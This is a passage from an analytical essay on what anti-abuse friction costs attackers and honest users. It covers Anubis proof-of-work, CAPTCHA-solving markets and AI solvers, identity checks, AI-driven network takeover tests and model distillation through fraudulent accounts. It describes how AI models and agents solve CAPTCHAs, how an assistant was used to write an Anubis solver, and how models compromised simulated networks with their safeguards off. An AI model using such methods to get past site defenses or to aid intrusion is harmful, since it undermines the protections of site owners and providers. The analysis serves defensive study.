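Computing time is also cheap compared with queries to a large language model. If renting a processor core costs 2 cents an hour, a puzzle that keeps the core busy for a minute costs an attacker about 0.03 cents. A typical query to Fable already costs 2.8 cents at metered rates, so the puzzle would raise the attacker's cost by about 1% while making honest users wait a minute for each answer.

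A puzzle makes more sense when access is free, but one hard enough to deter attackers may still take too long to solve. The voucher hunter in the earlier example expected to gain half a cent per query from the shop's chatbot. A puzzle would have to use 15 minutes of rented computing to cancel that gain, and customers would not wait that long to ask about opening hours.

Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, propose protecting networks of connected devices with puzzles of varying difficulty, decoys and forced delays. In their main example, 10,000 attempts cost an attacker about $147. But $144 of this is for time spent waiting, valued at $50 an hour, a cost the attacker avoids by leaving a program running. They put the cost of computing the puzzles at $3.20, but their own inputs multiply to 32 cents.

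### Anubis

A single web page is worth much less to the company that copies it than a voucher is to a thief, so even a very small charge might matter. Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso first released in January 2025, requires visitors to solve a puzzle before they can reach a website, "just like Hashcash", as Iaso writes in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*. Iaso wrote the program after Amazon's crawler, which fetches web pages automatically, overloaded Iaso's server.

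The visitor's browser has to find a number that, when appended to a text from the site, gives a hash beginning with d zeros. Each hexadecimal digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so an attempt succeeds with probability 1/16^d, and the browser needs 16^d attempts on average.

Solving times depend heavily on the software. Ormandy's *Anubis*, a critical analysis from August 2025, measured about 2 million hashes a second on the small server that Google offers for free. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) assumed half a million a second for a browser and 50 million for an efficient program outside the browser. The table uses these speeds.

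| Difficulty | Average hashes | In a browser | On the free server | With an efficient program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the default) | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 34 seconds | 8 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

An Anubis solution covers many requests, while a Hashcash stamp covers one email to one person. When a browser solves an Anubis puzzle, the site sends it a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each later request. By default, the cookie is valid for seven days. A crawler that fetches 100,000 pages with one cookie has calculated less than one hash per page. In the attack condition, the puzzle adds to F, the cost of an account, and leaves c at zero. With 100,000 requests per cookie, F/m is close to zero.

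Ormandy estimated the cost of getting into every site protected by Anubis, assuming one site for each of the 11,508 people who had bookmarked the program on GitHub. The free server could solve one puzzle per site in about six minutes, and the resulting cookies would last a week. Ormandy put the total cost at about $0.

People can't spread the work in this way. Zakaria argued in July 2026 that a crawler solves the puzzle once and reuses the cookie, while a person waits and uses up battery on every fresh visit. Zakaria called this a regressive tax because it most burdens people with phones and weak devices. People using text browsers or other programs that can't run JavaScript, the language the puzzle is written in, may not get in at all. In an April 2025 discussion, *anubis works*, someone on a train reported having to solve a new puzzle for every page because the train's internet address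 kept changing.

After Anubis stopped an AI assistant from reading a Linux mailing list, Zakaria had the assistant write a program that solves Anubis's puzzles. Zakaria estimated that a million solutions a day would waste about 23 years of human time each year. That total assumes each puzzle takes two seconds of someone's attention, and nobody has counted the daily solutions.

Rate limiting is a better argument for Anubis than the price of computing. Iaso told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the program is "mostly doing rate limiting". In a discussion of Ormandy's article, the forum user Symbiote pointed out that a site can easily limit a crawler that sends all its requests from a few addresses. Large crawlers therefore spread their requests over many. If a cookie works only from the address that received it, a crawler must solve a new puzzle for each address, or 500,000 puzzles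 for 500,000 addresses. At difficulty 4, though, Ormandy's free server could solve that many in a little over four hours.

### What happened on sites that installed it

Site owners report that Anubis has large effects, though on these figures it should stop hardly anyone. In *Anubis*, Tumbleson (2026) described installing it on a hobby site with statistics about the video game Halo Infinite, after traffic had jumped from 50,000 to 4 million requests a day and the site had been down for hours. In about six hours, Anubis issued some 468,000 puzzles and received only 1,479 solutions, or 0.3%. The solved puzzles took 0.37 seconds on average. The load on the server dropped to almost nothing.

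The 0.3% doesn't measure the human share of visitors, because a person solves one puzzle and then browses freely, while a crawler that ignores the puzzle gets a new one with every request. Some of the 1,479 solvers may also have been automated. The puzzle stopped far more requests than Anubis's rules for unwanted crawlers, which turned away about 52,000 without issuing a puzzle. Anubis also let Google's search crawler through about 60,000 times.

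Duke University Libraries' *impact of bots* describes a catalog that normally received about one request a second and stopped working when bots sent more than 40 a second. The library began installing Anubis in June 2025 and noticed that its sites responded much faster, though it gives no measurement. On a forum page about *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, someone from the publishing services Journal.fi and Edition.fi said that traffic had fallen by 60 to 70% after a few months with Anubis and that no visitors had reported being blocked, though people who can't open a site may not report it. The drop also caused an unexpected problem for journals that had to report visitor numbers to funders, because their new figures were much lower than the old ones.

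These accounts all come from site owners, without a similar unprotected site for comparison, and waves of crawling can end by themselves. Still, a pass rate of 0.3% is hard to explain unless most of the crawlers never tried to solve the puzzle. Duke's explanation is that bots usually can't run the JavaScript. If so, the puzzle tests the crawler's software, and its difficulty hardly matters. The test stops working once crawler operators improve their software, and they need to do that only once to get past it on every site that uses Anubis.

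Crawlers have begun to solve Anubis's puzzles. By August 2025, Andy (2025), in *Anubis for Debian Server?*, had relayed news that they had learned to do so. That November, the administrator Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, reported good results but expected crawlers to adapt when enough sites used Anubis. Ryabitsev-Prime, who helps run the Linux developers' site kernel.org, reported evidence of bots solving puzzles at difficulty 5 and said that at difficulty 6 the site was usable only for "extremely patient people".

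Each step in difficulty multiplies the work by 16 for crawlers and people alike. If the puzzle takes 0.37 seconds at difficulty 4, as on Tumbleson's site, it takes about a minute and a half at difficulty 6. A crawler's operator with an efficient program can solve that harder puzzle in a third of a second.

Ryabitsev-Prime joked that difficulty 6 might set fire to a household television that crawlers were using to relay their requests. Others in the discussion thought the solving happened on central servers. If it happened on other people's televisions, the crawlers' operators would pay nothing for the computing, like the spammers with a million hijacked computers.

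On the page that visitors see while they wait, Anubis's developers describe the puzzle as a placeholder until they can better recognize automated browsers. Techaro's *Anubis*, the project's introduction, calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" and says most sites shouldn't need it. It warns that Anubis blocks small crawlers and may block useful ones such as the Internet Archive's, unless the site's owner makes an exception.

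In September 2026, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version would offer puzzles that need a lot of memory as well as processor time. These have the same purpose as the memory puzzles for email, and could narrow the gap between a crawler's server and a visitor's phone. But as long as one solution gives a week of access, a crawler can still use it to fetch thousands of pages.

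## CAPTCHAs and identity checks: friction that can be bought

Computational puzzles require machine time, which attackers can rent cheaply or steal, whereas a CAPTCHA requires human attention. The name dates from 2000 and stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A website gives the visitor a task that should be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. The site's computers have to create the tasks and check the answers, because a site with millions of visitors can't employ people to do it.

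A CAPTCHA doesn't check that the person who solves it is the person who wants the account. An attacker's program can send the picture to a worker in another country and type in the answer that comes back. By paying a small price for each puzzle, the attacker can open more accounts than one person would have the patience for, which a perfect CAPTCHA would prevent.

### A market for solved puzzles

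Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the CAPTCHA-solving trade as both customers and workers. They sent a puzzle every five minutes to eight solving services over about five months. They also signed up as workers at two sites that supplied the services with labor, and recorded the puzzles they received. They didn't want to help attackers by solving these puzzles, so they sent each one back to the same service as a paying customer.

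In 2006 workers were bidding to solve CAPTCHAs for about $10 per thousand. By mid-2008 a typical offer was $1.50 per thousand, and by 2010 it was 75 cents, though some workers earned only 50 cents. The services that sold these solutions to attackers commonly charged $2 per thousand and sometimes only $1. Anyone with an internet connection could do the work, so recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. At one site the hundred best-paid workers averaged $106 a month in December 2009. A month later, after the site cut its bonuses, the average fell to $47.

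The services were good for the money. The median answer took 14 seconds, and all but one of the services got 86 to 89% of answers right. Customers could also buy answers to new kinds of puzzle. In December 2009 Microsoft began using one in which visitors had to find the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs. About five weeks later a service called DeCaptcher offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Its workers took 39 seconds instead of 17 and got fewer than half right.

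### Why software lost to labor in 2010

A solving program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to run, so it pays only if its owner can use it often enough. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of a program that costs $10,000 to develop and solves 30% of the puzzles it attempts. That is about the success rate of a real program they tested against an older version of reCAPTCHA, a widely used CAPTCHA service. At 50 cents per thousand, $10,000 would buy 20 million correct answers from human workers. The program would need about 67 million attempts to produce that many.

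The site would probably change its puzzle before then. CAPTCHAs reverse the roles in most contests between attackers and defenders, where the attacker invents new variants and the defender has the harder job of recognizing them. A site can switch to a new puzzle fairly cheaply, while the attacker has to write new software to recognize it. The site can also detect a popular program because the overall share of wrong answers changes. News of the reCAPTCHA solver came out in mid-December 2009, and by late January reCAPTCHA had a new version that the program couldn't solve. The owner of one solving service, who had tried automation, told the researchers it was "a big waste of time."

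They added that a technological breakthrough could reverse this.

### What an AI solver costs now

An ordinary laptop can now solve picture CAPTCHAs. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) combined two free vision models on one, without training either model on CAPTCHAs, and their program passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%). Sixteen months earlier, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) had tested general-purpose AI agents on 20 types of puzzle and found that all of them scored far below the human success rate of 93.3%. The most successful agent cost $66.40 for one run through the set. The two tests are very different, since a program built for one service has an easier job than an agent facing 20 types of puzzle.

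Sivakorn and Gottlieb say their solver costs nothing beyond storage and a little electricity, but it also occupies a computer. Successful sessions averaged 81 seconds and failed ones 282, for an overall average of 96. If each session occupies one rented processor core at 2 cents an hour, a thousand successful sessions cost about 58 cents. An attacker could pay less by running several sessions at once on the same core, but might also have to rent internet addresses to avoid suspicion.

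Commercial prices are in the same range. The software price tracker xpay listed CapSolver, which relies mainly on AI, at 80 cents per thousand reCAPTCHA puzzles in May 2026. The comparison site AIMultiple put Anti-Captcha, which relies mainly on human workers, at around $2.99.

With these figures the break-even looks quite different. If D is the cost of developing the program, h the price of a correct answer from someone else, r the program's running cost per correct answer and p its success rate, then

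attempts needed = D / ((h − r) × p)

The table uses 58 cents per thousand as the running cost in 2026. Motoyama and colleagues compared their program with workers' wages, so the second row assumes that workers now receive half of the $2.99, the same share they received at DeCaptcher.

| Program | Alternative | Price per thousand | Attempts to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, $10,000 to develop, 30% success | Workers' wages | $0.50 | 67 million |
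| 2026, $10,000 to develop, 92.6% success | Workers' wages (assumed) | $1.50 | 12 million |
| The same | A human solving service | $2.99 | 4.5 million |
| The same, but $1,000 to develop | A human solving service | $2.99 | 450,000 |
| 2026, $10,000 to develop | An AI solving service | $0.80 | almost 50 million |

The $1,000 is a guess, but Sivakorn and Gottlieb had an AI model write the program, so development has clearly become cheaper. An attacker who can buy from an AI service has little reason to build their own program. The service has more reason to build one because it can spread the cost over all its customers.

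Solving the puzzles in bulk with a general-purpose AI assistant is still expensive. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave Claude Sonnet 5 written instructions and no special software. It solved 95.5% of puzzles with nine separate pictures, at 15 cents each, and 50.5% of those that divide one picture into sixteen squares, at 27 cents each. These prices are 50 to 90 times Anti-Captcha's. As with other agents, the tokens from repeated calls add up, averaging 272,000 per nine-picture puzzle. The assistant was also so slow that some live sessions expired.

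Other general-purpose systems cost less, but still more than a worker. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists one at $2.40 per hundred puzzles and another at $3 to $13. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates less than 10 cents per success on easy types and ten to a hundred times as much on hard ones. These prices would make it too expensive to open a million email accounts, but 15 cents for a single CAPTCHA adds little when an AI agent is buying a $200 ticket.

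### Whether sites can still change the puzzle

In 2010 defenders' main advantage was that they could change the puzzle faster than attackers could rewrite their software. Salman and Bicakci built a solver that largely updates itself. A small, fast program handles the pictures it recognizes and sends the rest to a slower, more general image model, whose answers become training examples for the fast program. The fast program usually learned a new kind of object after one or two puzzles, without anyone labeling pictures for it.

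They also simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA's operator changed its images every month to defeat the fast program. A change could cut the fast program's accuracy from 83% to zero, but the slower model still worked on the new images, and the fast program used its answers to recover each time. Answers from a slower model that was right only about 70% of the time worked as well for this as perfect answers.

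The simulated operator kept asking the same kind of question, though. Changing the task can be more effective. Wang and colleagues added counting and precise positioning to a puzzle in which the visitor selects an animal, and the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to zero. Sites can also check how the visitor solves the puzzle. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of puzzles across eight types when only the answer counted, and 23.8% when its clicks and drags also had to pass a check. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under the stricter rule, with 45%. Stronger models have come out since, so current success rates may be higher.

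If no AI can solve a puzzle, an attacker can still pay human workers, whose clicks and drags look like any other visitor's. Scrapfly, which sells tools for collecting web data, says that AI solvers struggle with the more than 1,250 puzzle variants from the company Arkose Labs and that services with human workers do better. It lists a price of $2 to $3 per thousand. A site that defeats the AI solvers may raise the attacker's cost from 80 cents per thousand to about $3. Raising it much further would require a puzzle that takes people longer, and the site's own visitors would have to solve it too.

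The voucher hunter expects to gain half a cent from each query to the shop's chatbot, so one puzzle per query would not be enough to stop the attack. A human service would solve it for 0.3 cents ($2.99 per thousand), and an AI service for 0.08 cents. To make the attack unprofitable, the shop would have to demand two puzzles before every question, or seven if the attacker used the AI service, and few customers would put up with even two.

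### What attackers buy solutions for

Many newer CAPTCHAs show most visitors no puzzle at all. A program on the page records mouse movements and other behavior, and the CAPTCHA company uses this data to estimate whether the visitor is human. If the visitor seems human, the company issues a short-lived pass, which the website checks with the company. Google's passes last two minutes.

CAPTCHA-solving services adapted by selling the passes. *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues) explains that the attacker sends the service the address of the target page. A worker's browser then appears to be on that page, the worker completes the test, and the service sends the resulting pass to the attacker. The services examined charged $1 to $4 per thousand, close to 2010 prices.

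Because workers now receive the target's address, a researcher posing as a worker can see which sites attackers target. Nguyen and colleagues did this at two services for 92 days in 2023. Their software changed a code in each request so that the test failed, which let them record the attacks without helping the attackers. They counted 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites.

About 60% of the requests were for Twitter, mostly to create accounts in bulk. The researchers classified the targets that came up repeatedly. Of the requests for those targets, 78% were for spam, scams or automated accounts, including accounts on games and dating sites. Another 16% were for gaining an unfair advantage, such as pirated downloads, driving-test appointments or repeated use of introductory offers. OpenAI's developer site was one of the targets in this group. Fraud made up about 2%, and a similar share involved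 activities that may have been harmless, including downloads of government records from 79 sites.

The shares describe the customers of two services, and the researchers couldn't tell how many attackers succeeded, because a site can still reject someone who has passed the CAPTCHA. But the price matters little for valuable targets. The data include 1,632 attempts to get event tickets, including tickets for Taylor Swift's concerts in Brazil. At $4 per thousand, solving all of those CAPTCHAs would have cost about $6.50, and solving all 425,257 in the collection would have cost about $1,700.

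### What the same puzzle costs a visitor

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve about 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds that popular websites use. The table compares the participants' average solving times with the best published results the researchers found for automated solvers.

| CAPTCHA | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
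|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, one click | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |

The programs' results come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. Still, by 2023 programs solved the puzzles faster and more accurately than people.

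A picture puzzle typically takes 20 seconds to solve, which costs about 8 cents for someone who values their time at $15 an hour. An attacker can buy the same solution for 0.3 cents or less, so the test costs an honest visitor at least 28 times as much as it costs the attacker.

Some visitors leave rather than solve a CAPTCHA. In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 people, or 30%, quit before the end. That figure overstates how many customers a shop would lose to one CAPTCHA, because each participant faced ten. But between a quarter and nearly half of those who quit did so before solving the first, or roughly 8 to 15% of everyone who started. People who thought they were testing a sign-up form were more than twice as likely to quit as people who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. Participants were paid to stay, unlike a shop's customers.

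CAPTCHAs are harder for some people than for others. Older people took longer on nearly every type. A 70-year-old needs about 11 seconds more than a 30-year-old on the slowest puzzles, according to the researchers' trend line, though few participants were over 60. Blind visitors can't solve picture puzzles and depend on the site offering a spoken version, which researchers have repeatedly broken with speech recognition. Motoyama and colleagues mention an argument that solving services have a legitimate use in helping people with poor sight, who would then pay to get past the test.

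Behavior-based tests let most people skip the puzzle, but they favor visitors whom the CAPTCHA company already knows. Sivakorn and Gottlieb note that people with a well-established Google account may get through reCAPTCHA with one click. To make sure the puzzles appeared, the researchers had to use fresh browsers with no history. The browser of someone who blocks tracking for privacy looks much like a fresh one.

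### Phone numbers and payment cards

Most sites use a CAPTCHA once, when someone opens an account, so its price becomes part of F, the cost of an account, which the attacker spreads over m queries. Motoyama and colleagues made the same calculation for spam. An email brought in about 0.001 cents, and solving the CAPTCHA for a new webmail account cost 0.1 cents, so the account paid for itself after about 100 messages. The CAPTCHA was enough if the provider could close spammers' accounts before then. Otherwise, the provider needed a more expensive check, which Motoyama and colleagues advised saving for accounts approaching the break-even point because it also burdens honest users.

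Google was already doing something similar, asking for a phone number only after suspicious activity, such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market. The researchers heard that after the change, the accounts became "hard to come by at any price".

Sellers have since found plenty of phone numbers. The next table uses the University of Cambridge's prices for getting a fake account past phone verification, along with the voucher hunter's half a cent per query, to show how many queries the hunter must make from an account to recover its price. To stop the attack, the shop has to close accounts before they reach that number.

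| What each account requires | Price to the attacker | Queries to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA, solved by AI | 0.08 cents | 1 |
| CAPTCHA, solved by a worker | 0.3 cents | 1 |
| British phone number | 10 cents | 20 |
| American phone number | 26 cents | 52 |
| Japanese phone number | $4.93 | 986 |

With only a CAPTCHA at sign-up, the shop would have to recognize an attacker from the first query. If it also requires a phone number, it has a few dozen queries to do so when the number is British or American, and nearly a thousand when it is Japanese. But the shop can't make every attacker pay the price of a Japanese number unless it serves only customers who have one.

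Requiring a payment card also raises the cost of an account and lets the seller charge for excess use, but a card identifies the customer less reliably than it seems to. Motoyama's team paid the solving services with prepaid gift cards and took a confirmation call on an anonymous mobile phone, so even these wary businesses did not know that a university was studying them. Refusing prepaid cards also turns away honest customers who have no bank account.

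### Identity documents

AI companies have begun to ask for stronger proof of identity. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check for organizations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its API, including the reasoning model o3 and an image generator. Someone at the organization had to present a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. In 2026 OpenAI added a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security specialists verify their identity to get help with work that could also serve attackers. Anthropic has tightened its identity checks too.

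The 90-day rule matters more than the document's price. An attacker can use one passport to replace a banned organization only four times a year before needing another person's, but may be able to register a phone number again elsewhere or buy a new one in seconds. If each borrowed identity cost $20 and lasted for 670 queries, the average in the campaigns that Anthropic described, it would add 3 cents to each query, roughly doubling the cost of a typical query to Fable. The $20 is an assumption, since verified AI accounts have no well-documented market price, and people who solved puzzles full time for $47 a month might well have sold the use of their identity for less.

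Identity checks create a different risk for honest users, because a passport, unlike a phone number, is hard to change after a leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. People who ask an AI model about an illness or their government may also prefer not to have those questions stored with their passport. Other people can't pass an identity check at all. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people lack official proof of identity, and many others have documents that a foreign verification company won't accept.

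### Proving personhood without a name

Websites might avoid the privacy problem by asking users to prove that they are real people without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, checks each person once and gives them a single digital credential to keep on their phone. When they sign up at a website, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, together with a pseudonym that works only at that site.

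A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given site, so the site can refuse a second account or enforce a ban. The person's pseudonym is different at every other site, and sites can't match the pseudonyms even by comparing records. The issuer can't see where the person uses the credential. If the system worked as designed, an attacker who needed 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 people, and could never reuse a person at a site that had banned them. The price of an account would tend to rise as the attacker ran out of willing sellers, whereas the price of a solved CAPTCHA fell as more workers joined.

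The proposal moves the difficulty to the issuer, which has to recognize people who apply twice, replace lost credentials without handing out extra ones, and serve people whose documents are missing or whose government would rather exclude them. A person might collect several credentials if there are several issuers, but a single issuer could cut someone off from much of the internet. Adler and colleagues discuss these risks, along with the theft and sale of credentials. Requiring holders to confirm their identity regularly would make a sold credential less useful but bring back some of the friction.

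A credential also proves only that an account belongs to a person. The holder can still let a program send the queries, as people who use AI agents will legitimately want to do. A shop that accepted personhood credentials could therefore limit each customer to twenty questions a day, and opening a second account wouldn't get around the limit. But the shop would still have to decide whether to treat an AI agent asking those questions as a customer.

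## Attackers who pay the full price and still profit

A price deters an attacker only if it exceeds what the answer is worth to the attacker. A criminal who takes over a company's network, or a rival who trains a model on another company's answers, may gain thousands of times what the queries cost. Such attackers can pay for every query through a metered account and still profit. To deter them by price, the provider would have to charge far more than honest customers would pay.

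### What attacks cost in 2025

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tests how criminals might use language models and what it would cost them. It starts from the same problem as Florêncio and Herley's example of the customers' dogs. Someone who attacks a million people has to treat them all alike, because studying each victim takes human work. Ransomware, for example, locks every victim's files and demands money to unlock them, but some victims have backups and won't pay, while others would pay much more to keep one particular email private. A model can read every victim's files, so an attacker could tailor the demand to each person even when attacking many.

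Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker's finances with a simple formula:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

Attackers could raise the first term by using models to find out what each victim would pay for. Models could also lower the last term, which would make it worthwhile to attack programs with only a few hundred users. Few people look for flaws in such programs today. Finding one is probably much cheaper than in a program with millions of users, but the saving doesn't make up for having thousands of times fewer victims.

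The researchers ran several tests on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found about 300 passwords in them for $1.50. Cheap language models found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. The table gives the cost of each useful result for this test and four others.

| Test | Model cost | Useful results | Cost per result |
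|---|---|---|---|
| Half a million emails | $60–100 | Over 600 passwords | 10–17 cents |
| 680 recorded phone calls | Up to $15 | 3 incriminating conversations | Up to $5 |
| 200 browser extensions | $270 | 3 serious security flaws | $90 |
| 1 million images from the web | About $10,000 | 12 with private financial information | About $830 |
| Bank website | $3 | An order to transfer $500 | $3 |

A more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also inferred from the emails that one employee was having an affair. Reading the whole collection with that model would cost several thousand dollars, so a blackmailer would have to get at least that much from one victim to break even.

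The browser extensions, small programs that people add to a web browser, show that the model's bill can understate the cost of an attack. The model reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real, and the researchers had to check every report by hand. If each check took half an hour at $50 an hour, the checking would cost $1,350, five times the model's bill. Each extension had fewer than 1,000 users, so an attacker would need more than 9 cents per user to recover the $90.

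In the bank example, the attacker faced bigger obstacles than the model's $3 cost. The researchers assumed a security flaw that the bank's site didn't have, and the real site asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient. At $3 an attempt, stealing $500 is profitable if more than one attempt in 167 succeeds. The second confirmation therefore protects customers far better than any plausible token price would.

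Carlini and colleagues concluded that each of their attacks was probably too expensive to be profitable "for now". In their abstract, they more cautiously describe only some of the attacks as too expensive to use widely. That description fits the phone calls and the bank better, because the model cost so little in both.

### How quickly the same attack gets cheaper

The "for now" is there because prices are falling. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years, but their source, the research organization Epoch AI, gives that range per year. A ninefold fall every year would be a factor of 729 over three years. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

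Other measurements show slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving a mathematics problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.2-fold on a harder one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved about every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but did not fall steadily for the most advanced models.

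Du tracked the prices of models in each class, while Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed test score. A buyer of economy models in 2026 pays somewhat less than in 2025 and gets a much better model. Epoch AI's measure is the relevant one for an attacker with a fixed task, such as searching stolen emails for passwords. An attacker who needs the best model available can't count on the price falling, though the same money buys more capability each year.

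Between May 2025 and December 2026, the cost of the $270 search of the browser extensions would have fallen to about $42 at 3.2-fold a year, $8 at ninefold and less than $1 at fortyfold, which was Epoch AI's rate for one set of science questions. These are projections from test scores, and the cost of finding software flaws may follow a different trend. The $1,350 cost of checking the reports doesn't fall unless models can do the checking too.

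### $168 to take over a simulated company

In 2025 Carlini and colleagues made a now outdated assumption that models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and would therefore help mostly with easy targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

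AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model fees, and its fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

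The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make them refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A paying customer would face the safeguards, and a well-run company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The $168 also leaves out the criminal's other work, such as choosing a victim and collecting a ransom.

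Even so, metering can do little here unless something else makes most attempts fail. Suppose control of a company's network is worth $100,000 to a criminal. At $168 an attempt, the attack is profitable even if only one attempt in 500 succeeds. If every attempt succeeded, OpenAI would have to raise its prices almost 600-fold to remove the profit, and honest customers would pay the same increase.

### Copying a model through its answers

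Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same with someone else's model by buying access and collecting its answers, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, the scale differed greatly from company to company. The table shows what their exchanges would cost at Fable's rates, assuming either 1,000 input and 500 output tokens per exchange or, for long programming exchanges, 20,000 input and 2,000 output tokens. Claude's prices at the time were different.

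| Company | Exchanges alleged | Cost if short | Cost if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $4,200 | $36,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | $95,000 | $816,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $364,000 | $3.1 million |
| Total | 16.55 million | $463,000 | $4.0 million |

Phone numbers for the 24,000 accounts would have added only about $6,000 at the American price.

Developing a leading model costs far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and newer models are generally more expensive. At the low end, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

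The copier still needs a model to train, computers to train it on and people who know how, so the answers save only part of the cost of development. The tokens have to cost less than that saving, which is an easy condition to meet. If the answers saved 5% of a $100 million project, they would be worth $5 million, more than the higher estimate for all three companies combined. Anthropic would have had to charge about $6 per exchange, over 200 times the price of a typical query to Fable, for the 16.55 million exchanges to cost $100 million.

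Copiers also pay to save time. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. A developer that can copy a rival's newest abilities so quickly saves months of development as well as money.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also said that the Chinese government probably knew about this and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. A total in the billions fits the lower cost estimate better, because the short exchanges in the table add up to about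 25 billion tokens and the long ones to more than 360 billion.

According to the agencies, the companies kept their costs down by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, which would have made the tokens cheaper than the metered rates in the table. The companies also used the resellers known as transfer stations. Anthropic found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with the copiers' queries mixed in among those of unrelated customers.

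Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Anthropic and the American agencies also call the technique legitimate, so this defense doesn't address their complaint about fraudulent accounts and broken terms. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

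The volumes aren't enough to settle that question, because a few well-chosen responses may teach a model more than millions of ordinary ones. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic cites the campaigns to support limits on chip exports to China, and Chinese developers have an interest in getting credit for their own work.

Most paid misuse harms third parties, but copying a model harms its provider. If the copiers paid the metered rates, Anthropic earned money on every exchange but lost some of its lead over a competitor. It therefore has a strong commercial reason to look for copiers, and may not have such a strong one to look for fraudsters who use Claude to deceive other people.

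### Making the copier waste queries

Since a copier can afford the queries, a provider might try to make them less useful. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) built a "knowledge honeypot", named after the decoys security researchers use to attract attackers. It consists of true information that is useless to a copier. For instance, someone copying a medical model might learn a lot about humoral pathology, the abandoned theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes illness.

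The defense is aimed at programs that choose their next question from the answers they have already received. Such a program looks for unfamiliar terms, because it learns most by asking about things its copy doesn't yet know. The defense works in three steps:

1. The provider prepares a network of 1,500 useless topics for each field. Every topic leads to three others in the network, and none leads back to useful material.
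2. Software scores each user's questions for signs of systematic copying. Once the score passes a threshold, it adds a sentence to the normal answer that mentions one of the prepared topics.
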